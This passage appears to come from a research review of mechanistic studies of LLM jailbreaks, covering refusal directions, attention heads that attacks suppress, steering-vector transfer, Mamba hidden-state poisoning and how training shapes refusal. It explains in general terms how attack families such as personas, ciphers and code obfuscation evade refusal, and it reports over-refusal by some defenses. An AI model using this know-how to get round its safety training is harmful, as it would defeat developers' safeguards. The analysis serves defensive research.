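Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied the same question in individual attention heads of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They had noticed that the middle layers still show a good deal of the refusal direction during successful jailbreaks, and wanted to know which heads an attack disables and which still carry the signal. They pooled several kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, iterative rewriting and prompts with many examples. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only the successful jailbreaks for which the model refused the plain version of the request, leaving 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

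Starting from the refusal direction in a middle layer, they worked backwards through the model's weights to find how each earlier head contributes to it. This gave every head a score for every prompt. They then compared the spread of scores between types of prompt, using the overlap of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

Yin and colleagues kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than half. Among these, they looked for heads whose scores on jailbreaks had also moved away from their scores on plain harmful requests. For example, if a head's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4 on plain harmful requests and from 3 to 7 on jailbreaks, the overlap would be 0.25.

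| Model | Heads examined | Stable under attack | Suppressed by attack | Strengthened by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

Most of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened ones are in layers 5 to 12. To test whether the suppressed heads matter, the researchers pushed them against the refusal direction on plain harmful requests that the models normally refuse. Doing this to eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2, while doing it to about 20 random heads reached only 4% and 10%. Changing a few early heads this way is therefore enough to produce something like a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also use other routes.

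The evidence for the strengthened heads is weaker. Suppressing them during jailbreaks reduced the middle layers' activity by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so they are one of several sources of the surviving signal. Their survival is also partly true by definition, since the researchers selected heads whose scores rise under attack.

It is less certain that what survives is recognition of harm. Yin and colleagues divided each head's score between the words of the harmful request and the words the attack had added. Suppressed and strengthened heads responded almost alike to the request itself. The difference came from the added words, which lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about the same amount. A head that responds to the added words may be detecting that a prompt looks like an attack rather than that the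 request is harmful. Under the working definition, a refusal based on such heads would itself have a wrong trigger.

The study also complicates the order of the steps. Zhao and colleagues placed harm before refusal by position in the text. Here, the heads that attacks suppress are in earlier layers than the heads that still signal a warning, and both are read near the end of the prompt. "Early" and "late" therefore may not mean the same thing in the two kinds of study.

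### Whether a family keeps its place from study to study

A useful grouping should put the same family of jailbreaks in the same group no matter who measures it. The groupings in these studies only partly match those in the earlier ones.

| Attack family | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and role-play | Mostly kept | Lost or weakened |
| Code obfuscation | Lost | Lost or weakened |
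| Iterative rewriting | Lost in Chua and colleagues' study; returns in later layers in He and colleagues' | Kept |
| Optimised suffixes | Mostly kept | Lost in Zhao and colleagues' and Arditi and colleagues' studies; kept in He and colleagues' |
| Persuasion | Lost in a large minority of cases | Less clear |

The stage groupings are most consistent across studies for persona attacks and code obfuscation. The persona result appears in several model families, though less clearly in Qwen2 (Zhao and colleagues) and Qwen2.5 (Chua and colleagues). It also fits Ball and colleagues' example of a persona that usually succeeded while barely lowering the harm signal. For code obfuscation, He and colleagues' probe results on Llama 2 match Chua and colleagues' map.

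The studies disagree most clearly about suffixes. Both results could be correct because the studies measure different things: a direction sums over the whole activation, while an attention head is one contributor to it. But an attack that lowers refusal belongs in a different group from one that outweighs it, and these studies don't yet show which of the two a suffix does.

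## Whether a shared effect shows a shared cause

In Ball and colleagues' experiments, a vector built from one attack reversed many others, while Kirch and colleagues' probes mostly failed on attacks they were not trained on. People cite the first result as evidence for one mechanism and the second as evidence for many, but neither effect is enough to establish its cause.

### What a push towards refusal can prove

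The argument from transfer says that if one vector reverses many jailbreaks, the jailbreaks share a mechanism. A small model shows where this can go wrong. Suppose a language model registers harm with strength $h$, and a share $t$ of that signal reaches the start of the answer as a refusal signal $m$:

$$m = h \cdot t$$

The model refuses when $m$ is above 10. A persona attack lowers $t$ to 0.2 without changing $h$, and a cipher lowers $h$ to 4 without changing $t$. The two attacks disrupt different parts of the process, but both lower $m$ to 4.

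| Prompt | $h$ | $t$ | $m$ | $m$ after a push of 10 | $m$ after repairing $t$ | $m$ after repairing $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 20 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Persona attack | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Cipher | 4 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless request | 3 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Raising $m$ by 10 stops both attacks, though they share only their result. It also makes the model refuse the harmless request. Repairing $t$ or $h$ stops only the attack that damaged it, without making the model refuse the harmless request.

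Ball and colleagues' random vector shows that not every disturbance of the same size reverses the jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether any push towards refusal would. Their harmfulness vector would have been a good control, because they built it without using jailbreaks. Adding it made Vicuna 13B refuse a question about online gardening communities and made Qwen refuse to suggest polite ways of asking for something, while MPT hedged and then answered. If that vector had reversed the jailbreaks as effectively as the jailbreak vectors did, we would have learned about refusal from the transfer, but very little about jailbreaks.

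Ball and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The only benchmark they used to check for side effects was MMLU, and a model can keep most of its MMLU score while refusing harmless questions, such as ones about gardening.

Transfer does show that most attacks on the four susceptible models neither disabled refusal itself nor found a way around it. If they had, a push towards refusal should not have worked against them. These attacks therefore left the last part of the process working.

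### Which token the vectors came from

Zhao and colleagues raise a more specific objection. They argue that activations at the last token before the answer mainly reflect whether the model will accept or refuse, so jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts there because the model accepts both. At that token, the average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted. They list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' paper among the studies that use activations from this token.

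The published description makes it hard to tell whether the objection applies. Ball and colleagues say they read the "last instruction token", which sounds like the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues find the representation of harm. Elsewhere, Ball and colleagues call it the "end of instruction token", which could be the closing marker. They also computed a second harmfulness vector, averaged over the whole prompt, because Arditi and colleagues had linked the closing markers to the decision to refuse. That precaution makes more sense if their original token was a marker. The second vector led to similar conclusions, though the drops in measured harmfulness were weaker in every model except MPT. This check covered the harm measurements but not the jailbreak vectors used for steering.

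If the token was the closing marker, the similarity between jailbreak vectors is much weaker evidence of a shared cause. The control vectors don't rule out that the jailbreak vectors mostly encode acceptance. The Italian translations rarely worked as jailbreaks, so a vector that mostly encoded acceptance would differ from the Italian one just as the jailbreak vectors did.

The way Ball and colleagues built their vectors counts against the objection. They averaged over 282 requests for each attack, apparently whether or not the attack had succeeded. On Vicuna 13B, an attack that hides the request among writing tasks worked on 33% of requests, and one that dictates a data format worked on 26%, so most of the activations behind those two vectors came from prompts the model refused. Subtracting the vectors still left only 1% and 3% of jailbreaks working. However, the researchers scaled all vectors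 to the same length before steering, which would magnify even a small acceptance component, so this is only moderate evidence that the vectors encode something besides acceptance.

### What a failing probe can prove

If a probe trained on some attacks fails on a new one, the new attack does not necessarily work differently. The probe's training set may have been too small, or the probe may have learned the style of the attacks in that set, as Wang and colleagues' probes learned the phrasing of harmful questions.

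An activation has several thousand entries, so a probe trained on a thousand or so prompts can usually separate them in many different ways. Training picks whichever works best on the known attacks, and may miss a signal shared by all attacks if another happens to separate the training prompts more cleanly. So finding a poor signal doesn't prove that a good one is missing.

Zhao and colleagues' harm detector is a useful comparison because it can be trained without jailbreaks. They report that it too can fail on material from outside its domain, and that it classified better once its harmful examples included requests the model had wrongly accepted. Its failures therefore depend partly on the choice of examples.

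Kirch and colleagues' result is still some evidence for many mechanisms. They probed the last token of the prompt, near where a common refusal signal should be easy to detect, and they tried non-linear probes as well as linear ones. A fair test would use the refusal direction itself to predict which of the same held-out attacks succeed. If it predicted success where the trained probes failed, the problem would be in the probes. If it also failed, the many-mechanisms view would have much better support than it has now.

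Two different explanations of one jailbreak don't prove that there are two mechanisms either. Kumar and Ahuja restored refusal in the firearms case with two changes at layer 11 or five different changes at layer 3. Both explanations can be right, because layer 11's activations depend on layer 3's, and a fault can be corrected where it starts or at a later layer.

In the small model, a correction can also restore refusal without undoing what the attack did. The persona attack has $h$ = 20 and $t$ = 0.2. Raising $t$ to 0.6 restores refusal, since 20 × 0.6 = 12. Raising $h$ to 60 does too, although the attack didn't change $h$. Kumar and Ahuja's method only copies values from the refused version of the request, which excludes extreme corrections of this kind but not milder ones.

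### Many causes, one bottleneck

Most of the results fit a compromise in which attacks interfere with different things early in processing, but their effects converge on a weak refusal signal just before the answer. Vectors would then transfer when researchers apply them near that point, and explanations of single jailbreaks would look varied when they start from earlier layers.

Ball and colleagues' tests at different depths are consistent with this. In Qwen1.5 14B, subtracting a jailbreak vector at layer 4 left 63 to 74% of jailbreaks working, only slightly fewer than the 77% left by a random vector. At layer 15 the jailbreak vectors left between 0.4 and 23% working, and at layer 20, the layer used in the main experiment, almost none. But steering tends to be weak in early layers whatever its purpose, and these averages include each vector's effect on its own attack, so the failure at layer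 4 doesn't show that attacks differ there.

Kumar and Ahuja also found a pattern that a bottleneck at the markers before the answer would produce. At layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B, the changes that restored refusal were mostly on tokens of the user's prompt. By layer 15 they had shifted towards the markers, and Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern. But a transformer has to bring information to the end of the prompt for any decision about how to begin its answer, so the pattern is not specific to jailbreaks.

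Iterative rewriting is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck reading, which implies that no jailbreak should succeed while the refusal signal is strong. In the small model none could, because any $m$ above 10 produces a refusal. However, Chua and colleagues found rewritten prompts that succeeded in Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction active. They also report in their introduction that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their map contradicts this for iterative rewriting.

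The refusal direction may not be the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues think it mainly carries surface cues for refusing, so a rewritten prompt could score high on it without the model being about to refuse. Another possibility is that rewriting adds enough weight to compliance to outweigh an intact refusal signal. The bottleneck would then be the balance between compliance and refusal, but that explanation, like the one based on He and colleagues' attention heads, comes close to restating that the jailbreak worked.

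An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing the strength of the active signal. If the signal is real but outweighed, strengthening it a little should restore refusal, and removing it should make the jailbreak succeed more often. If it is a surface cue, modest changes to it should make little difference. Until someone runs this experiment, the bottleneck reading fits persona jailbreaks well but is doubtful for jailbreaks that rewrite the request.

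### How software security counts flaws

Software engineers have long had to separate causes from effects, and they keep separate lists for the two. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), published by the non-profit organisation MITRE, catalogues types of flaw in software and hardware. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) catalogues the techniques that attackers use. The two lists are cross-referenced, and a flaw can be linked to several techniques or a technique to several flaws.

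SQL injection is the standard example of different attacks exploiting one weakness. A vulnerable program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the database may run the text as part of the command. One attacker reads stolen records off the web page. Another, whose page shows no records, asks the database yes-or-no questions and infers the data from how the page behaves. CAPEC lists these as separate patterns, but both exploit the same CWE weakness, and keeping the user's text separate from the command stops both.

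Attack families such as personas and ciphers correspond to entries in CAPEC, a catalog of attack patterns. Wrong-trigger vulnerabilities, if researchers could identify them, would correspond to entries in CWE, a catalog of weaknesses. Most jailbreak taxonomies list attack patterns without identifying the weaknesses they exploit. Researchers who count thirty kinds of jailbreak have counted techniques, and the number of weaknesses could be smaller or larger.

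A third list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products. Under a long-standing rule, flaws that a developer could fix independently generally get separate numbers. This test of whether two flaws are one can be adapted to models.

### Counting by repair

Two attacks exploit the same vulnerability if one repair stops both without making the model refuse noticeably more harmless requests. If extra refusals were allowed, all jailbreaks would count as exploiting the same vulnerability, because making the model refuse everything would stop them all.

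Chua and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They tested models trained in several ways against the same four attacks, with GPT-4o judging the answers, and measured how often each model refused the harmless questions in XSTest. Their method, HARC, trains the harm and refusal signals to rise together. Plain refusal training uses the same data without linking the two signals. Circuit Breakers pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their original values, and RepBend bends activations along learned safety directions. The table gives percentages.

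| Model and repair | Iterative rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code obfuscation | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Plain refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| RepBend | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
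| Plain refusal training | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 2.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 51.5 | 48.3 | 64.7 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 100.0 |

On Qwen, RepBend stopped all four attacks but also refused every harmless question, so it fails the condition and its results there are not evidence of a shared cause. HARC meets the condition because it refused fewer harmless questions than the original models did. In the two models, it prevented 81 to 98% of the successful attacks that used rewriting, persuasion or nested fiction, but under a fifth of those that used code obfuscation. By this criterion, the four attacks exploit two vulnerabilities, one shared by the first three and another exploited by code obfuscation.

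Code obfuscation survived HARC's training because the training strengthens a harm or refusal signal in proportion to its existing strength, and prompts disguised as code produce almost no signal of either kind. How the attack works explains this failure, so it is better evidence of a separate cause than an unexplained failure would be.

The result is less clear-cut in Llama 3.1 70B, where HARC brought the other three attacks' success rates below 1% but also cut code obfuscation's from 69% to 24%. Two attacks may need separate fixes in a small model but be mostly fixed by the same one in a larger model of the same family.

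HARC's effect on the other three attacks doesn't show that they share one cause, because HARC combines coupling the signals at the prompt, coupling them in the answer, and ordinary refusal training. Versions with the coupling in only one of the two places were about as robust on average, but they differed in which attacks they handled best. Ordinary refusal training alone also sharply reduced the success of the same three attacks, so the grouping doesn't depend on the coupling. On Qwen, Circuit Breakers reduced the success of rewriting and persuasion by about a third but left that of nested fiction unchanged. A narrow enough defense might reveal further differences among the three.

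Sharing a repair also doesn't sort attacks into separate groups. In the small model, an attack that lowers $h$ to 12 and $t$ to 0.6 gives $m$ = 7.2. Repairing either one raises $m$ to 12, and the model refuses. This attack shares one repair with the persona attack and the other with the cipher attack, but those two attacks share none. Real attacks can be like this. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play wrappers, the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions each had little effect alone and a large effect together, so removing any one of them might be enough to stop the attack.

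A failed search for a common repair is weak evidence against a shared cause, because developers may have looked in the wrong place. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that developers patch the specific mechanism of each jailbreak and leave many similar jailbreaks possible. If each patch blocks only one attack, counting vulnerabilities by patches will give as many vulnerabilities as attacks, whether or not the attacks share a cause.

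### One flaw or thousands

Williams-King and colleagues' comparison with memory safety shows how the number of weaknesses depends on the level of description. In languages such as C, a program can write past the end of a list and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. They estimate that errors of this general class make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The whole class can be described as one weakness, but engineers also divide it into buffer overflows, out-of-bounds writes and the use of memory that the program has already released. Each of these kinds includes many individual bugs, and new ones appear wherever programmers write enough code. A patch removes one bug, whereas using a memory-safe language such as Rust or Go removes nearly the whole class.

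The four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B likewise count as four techniques, but as two vulnerabilities if HARC is the repair. Closer study can also raise the count. Role-play is one family of jailbreaks, but in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests its scenario and its closing instructions acted through different components. A developer who could change only those components would therefore need two repairs, while one who could retrain the whole model might need only one.

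## Whether the weakness comes from the architecture, the training or the individual model

Retraining a model can remove a weakness only if training put it there. If the transformer design causes jailbreaks, every transformer should have the same weakness, and models built differently should lack it or have another. If training causes them, the weakness should change when developers train the same design differently. Each model might also acquire its own flaws, so two transformers with similar training could fail for different reasons. Finding the same weakness in every model that learned to refuse would be evidence for a single weakness, while finding weaknesses that vary from model to model would be evidence for many.

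### Jailbreaks in models without attention

Attention lets a transformer look back at every earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory with each one. If jailbreaks depended on attention, Mamba models should resist them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested three models that depart from the transformer design: Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention; RWKV-6, which has a different kind of running memory; and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention. It compared them with two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

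The same kinds of attack worked on all five models. Dictating an agreeable opening for the answer succeeded on 98% of harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba, 98% in Mistral, 48% in RWKV-6, 32% in Zamba2 and 25% in Llama. Mistral and Llama are both transformers but are at opposite ends of that range, so whether a model has attention is a poor predictor of how easily it can be jailbroken.

Bosco and Srinivasan then checked whether the models represent harm in the same way. Nobody can compare two models' activations entry by entry, because each model arranges its space differently. They therefore ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation $R$ that best turns one set of activations into the other:

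$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$$

Here $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the activations of the source and target models, and the condition on $R$ means it can rotate the space but not stretch it. In the toy model, a quarter turn sends the harmfulness direction (3, 1) to (−1, 3). If a second model's harmfulness direction is (−1, 3), and the same turn also aligns the two models' other activations, then the models represent harm in the same way up to a rotation. A more flexible map could send (3, 1) anywhere, so a match under such a map would be weak evidence that the models are similar.

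A harm probe trained on Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when rotated into Falcon-Mamba. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the probe did worse than guessing. They also removed the rotated refusal direction from each target model and gave it plain harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that got a harmful answer when Llama was the source.

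| Model and place of removal | Nothing removed | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, so the imported direction worked just as well. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because a random direction alone broke a third of the refusals. Even so, a model doesn't need attention to form a refusal direction. The models probably learned from much of the same internet text, and their developers trained them to refuse similar requests, which could produce similar directions whatever the architecture.

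The design did affect where the researchers could find a usable direction, as the best layer output to use differed between designs. A direction computed from a layer's output, before the model added that output to the residual stream, controlled refusal, but one computed from the stream itself usually made the model produce broken text. The poor results with residual-stream directions seem to conflict with the success Arditi and colleagues had with them in transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan found a narrow range of strengths at which such directions work, which may explain part of the difference.

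Persona attacks were an exception. In Falcon-Mamba, strengthening the refusal direction whenever a probe flagged a prompt cut the success rate of attacks that dictate the reply's opening from 98% to 5%, but persona attacks fell only from 82% to 30%. In Mistral, the same method did not reduce the success of persona attacks. Suppressing a second, persona-specific direction lowered their success rate to 17.5% in Falcon-Mamba but did not work in RWKV-6 or Zamba2. Persona framing therefore seems to involve something besides the refusal direction in more than one architecture, and the remedy depends on the model.

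### A weakness that does follow the design

Mamba also has a weakness that its design explains. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short phrases that make a model forget what it has read. Its main experiments measure lost accuracy on a reading task, not jailbreaks, and the prompts contain no harmful requests for the models to refuse.

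Mamba's memory $h_t$ after token $t$ is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new token's input, $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives and $B_t$ sets how much of the new input enters. Both depend on the token. Suppose the memory is a single number and an ordinary token preserves 99% of it. Six such tokens leave 94% of the original. If an attacker finds tokens that preserve only 20%, six of them leave less than 0.01%. A transformer could still look back at the earlier text, but Mamba has only its memory.

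Le Mercier and colleagues gave models the abstract of one scientific paper, then a phrase meant to cause forgetting, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first. Without the phrase, Mamba 2.8B answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the seven phrases tested lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 points, about half or more of its margin over guessing.

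The comparison with transformers does not isolate the effect of architecture. Pythia 2.8B matches Mamba 2.8B in size and training text, but it scored barely above guessing even without the phrases, so it had little accuracy to lose. SmolLM3 3B, another transformer, stayed near-perfect throughout, but it had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a matched comparison, and they base their claim that the weakness is architectural on the mechanism.

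Attention seems to help. Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters and seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, kept near-perfect scores under all seven phrases. In a separate test of prompt injection, however, adding similar phrases before the injected instruction raised the average success score from 0.49 to 0.74 in Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 in Llama 3.3 70B.

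It is unclear whether forgetting would help anyone jailbreak a model. Safety training changes a model's weights, which no prompt can overwrite, and a phrase that erased the memory might erase the harmful request too. Forgetting could matter more when a developer writes safety rules into the prompt. Le Mercier and colleagues mention that risk but did not measure it. Their work shows that an architecture can create its own weakness, but it does not link that weakness to refusal.

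### Three ways of training the same models

To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to change the training method and keep the base model the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They started from the base versions to avoid interference from developers' own safety training, and gave each model three kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. The reasoning version adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

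The supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needed paired answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Differences between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore come partly from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues located refusal by activation patching. They ran a plain harmful request, replaced one component's activation with its value from a harmless request, and measured how far the model moved towards answering:

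$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

$L$ is the model's score for a word of refusal minus its score for a word of compliance. Suppose $L$ is 8 for the harmful request and −2 for the harmless one. If patching a component lowers $L$ on the harmful request to 3, then $\Delta$ = (3 − 8)/(−2 − 8) = 0.5, and the component accounts for about half of the difference between the two requests. If patching raises $L$ to 9, then $\Delta$ is −0.1, so the component had been reducing the model's tendency to refuse.

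| Base model | Supervised examples | Examples with reasoning | Preferences (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head dominates | One MLP layer dominates | Spread over MLP layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLP layers | Uneven, mostly MLP layers | Spread evenly over heads and MLP layers |
| Qwen3 8B | Mostly MLP layers | Mostly MLP layers | Mostly MLP layers |

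In Llama, the main influence on refusal moved from attention to MLP layers as the training changed. The dominant attention head under supervised training scored −0.33, meaning it worked against refusal. Its influence weakened to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. With reasoning, a single MLP layer near the output scored 0.90, meaning that replacing its output removed nearly all of the difference between refusing and answering.

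Qwen's refusals depended mainly on MLP layers whatever the method, but the roles of those layers changed. The most influential layers promoted refusal under supervised training and ORPO, while one of the most influential layers under reasoning suppressed it. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning.

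Training also changed how often attacks worked. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the base models gave harmful answers 51–59% of the time. Supervised training reduced this to 35–48%, and ORPO reduced it to 22% in Llama, 19% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma. ORPO also made all three models refuse about a third of the harmless questions in XSTest. A weakness caused by the transformer design alone should not vary this much with training.

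#### Whether the location of refusal predicts the attacks that work

Nguyen and colleagues link the components a model relies on to refuse requests to the attacks that work against it. After supervised training, role-play succeeded on 65% of requests in Llama, and reframing attacks succeeded on roughly 50 to 60% in Gemma. Reasoning and ORPO cut these rates sharply. Qwen resisted such attacks better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests, and one form of encoding still succeeded 18% of the time after ORPO. The researchers suggest that attention heads respond to particular words, so refusals that depend on them are easy to bypass by rewording the request, while reliance on MLP layers leaves a model vulnerable to encodings.

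This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, whose pattern of weaknesses was there before the safety training. The Qwen base model gave harmful answers to 33% of a second set of prompts, which was split equally among seven classes. Two of those classes were encodings, and each succeeded more than 70% of the time, so the other five must have averaged below 19%. Supervised training, reasoning and ORPO reduced these rates, but Qwen's particular weakness to encodings must come from something earlier.

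The patching experiments used plain harmful requests, so they show which components matter for ordinary refusals but not how a jailbreak affects those components. The attack rates for each class are based on only 60 prompts. Results also varied when the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts switching between refusal and compliance.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the differences between the three base models as architectural. But all three are transformers, and they differ in their pretraining text as well as in their numbers of layers and heads. Gemma 2 also learned partly by imitating a larger model. The experiment can therefore show that the results depend considerably on the base model, but not whether architecture or training is responsible. After the same supervised training, adding the refusal direction to Llama's residual stream cut its accuracy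 on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, while adding it at twice that strength at five of Gemma's layers barely changed Gemma's accuracy.

### The wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse

Developers' own chat models show similar differences. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, examined 13 models from four families, looking for the individual MLP neurons (the units inside an MLP layer) behind particular behaviours. For refusal, they measured the gap between the model's scores for opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". They then scrambled letters inside the alarming words of a harmful request and ran it again. Each neuron's importance is

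$$I_n = c_n \cdot \Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation and $c_n$ is how strongly its output pushes towards refusal words. A neuron with $c$ = 0.5 whose activation falls by 4 scores −2. One with $c$ = 0.01 whose activation falls by 40 scores only −0.4, because it reacts strongly but has little influence on the answer.

Liu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-ranked of Qwen3 4B's 350,208 neurons. The refusal gap fell by 57% on 200 HarmBench requests, while switching off 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%. But across 520 AdvBench requests, they counted only three answers as compliance, all with disclaimers. Another 57% of the answers changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and 18% became unclear. They concluded that the neurons control the form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses.

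Their numbers are not entirely consistent. In a smaller test with short answers, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as changing to compliance after the same intervention. The most likely reason is that this test used a looser definition of compliance, counting any answer without a stock refusal, as a phrase-matching judge does.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by dividing behaviours into two types. In an opposition circuit, post-training pushes against a habit from pretraining, such as answering whatever the user asks, and this push becomes concentrated in a few neurons. In a routing circuit, the behaviour comes from pretraining and depends on attention across many parts of the model. Of eight behaviours in Qwen3 4B, only refusal and resistance to false claims by the user weakened when the researchers switched off the neurons they had found. The other six, which included choosing a language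 and writing code, did not change.

The layout of refusal varied between models, even within the same family. Switching off 50 neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3 4B and by 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 therefore resembled Llama more than it resembled the Gemma generations before and after it.

Liu and colleagues think the post-training recipe explains these differences better than size does. Their evidence is a ratio that compares the last layer's contribution to the refusal gap with what the earlier layers accumulated. Across the 13 models, a higher ratio went with a larger effect from switching neurons off. Qwen3.5 models of 2 and 4 billion parameters had nearly equal ratios, 0.34 and 0.32, as the recipe explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, also from one generation, had ratios of 1.06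 and 0.23, a difference that the recipe alone cannot explain.

Nguyen and colleagues' results also weaken the recipe account, at least for Qwen. They replaced the developer's post-training with their own, and refusal still depended on MLP layers. This dependence may originate in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already leaned slightly towards refusal, and that post-training roughly quadrupled that leaning. When they compared the weights of Qwen2.5 7B before and after post-training, every change above their threshold was in the attention step rather than the MLP neurons. They interpret this as post-training teaching attention to send a stronger signal through existing neurons. If they are right, a weakness in refusal can't be blamed on safety training alone.

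### What one model cannot show

Many detailed accounts of jailbreaks are based on a single model, often a version of Llama. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), for example, used Llama 2 7B for the main experiments in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the model's computation, with internal features as points and the influence of one feature on another as links. The strength of a path is the product of its links. If an attack reduces one link from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other stays at 0.4, the path weakens from 0.2 to 0.04, a relative change of 0.8.

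The researchers averaged this change over the 20 strongest paths for each of 30 pairs of prompts. Larger changes correlated with attack success (0.46). Counts of suppressed or newly active features did not reliably predict success, and neither did overall differences between the graphs. Switching off the three leading features in each successful attack never stopped it. The researchers suggest that the attacks work through distributed pathways, which would favour the view that jailbreaks exploit more than one local fault.

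The evidence is thin. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation depends on four cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.72. The comparison prompts were harmless requests, often on other subjects, rather than the same harmful requests without the jailbreak, so some of the change in the paths may reflect the change of topic. Switching off three features is also a weak test, because attacks could share a single mechanism that involves dozens of features.

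Even a much larger experiment on Llama 2 could not identify the source of the weakness. Rerouted paths would look the same whether they occurred in every transformer, only in models with Meta's 2023 safety training, or only in this model. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a model with the same design but different training, and on one with similar training but a different design.

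### Which meaning of "architectural" fits

Findings about directions have replicated best across models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, Chua and colleagues found their four harm and refusal directions in five model families, and Bosco and Srinivasan transferred a direction from a transformer to models with other architectures. Whatever produces these directions is common to most models that learn to refuse.

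The models differ beneath that level. Llama's refusals depend on different components after different training, Qwen's stay in the MLP layers, and Gemma's layout changes between generations. Among the earlier exceptions, MPT's jailbreak vectors still worked without their harm component, and Ministral's probes transferred unusually well. These differences are compatible with a shared direction, since a signal can have the same direction in many models even if different components compute it. An attack that weakens the direction would then work on many models, while one that disables a particular head would not.

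This evidence best supports the second of the three meanings of "architectural", the organisation that a model acquires in training. "Training" has to include pretraining here, because Qwen's weakness to encodings preceded its safety training. The evidence counts against attention as the cause, but it doesn't rule out other features that transformers have in common. Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV receive instructions and other text in one stream of tokens, and they learn to predict text before they learn to refuse. Any of these shared features could make models easy to jailbreak, and none of these comparisons varies them. The experiments also don't involve the third meaning, the filters and other software around a deployed model.

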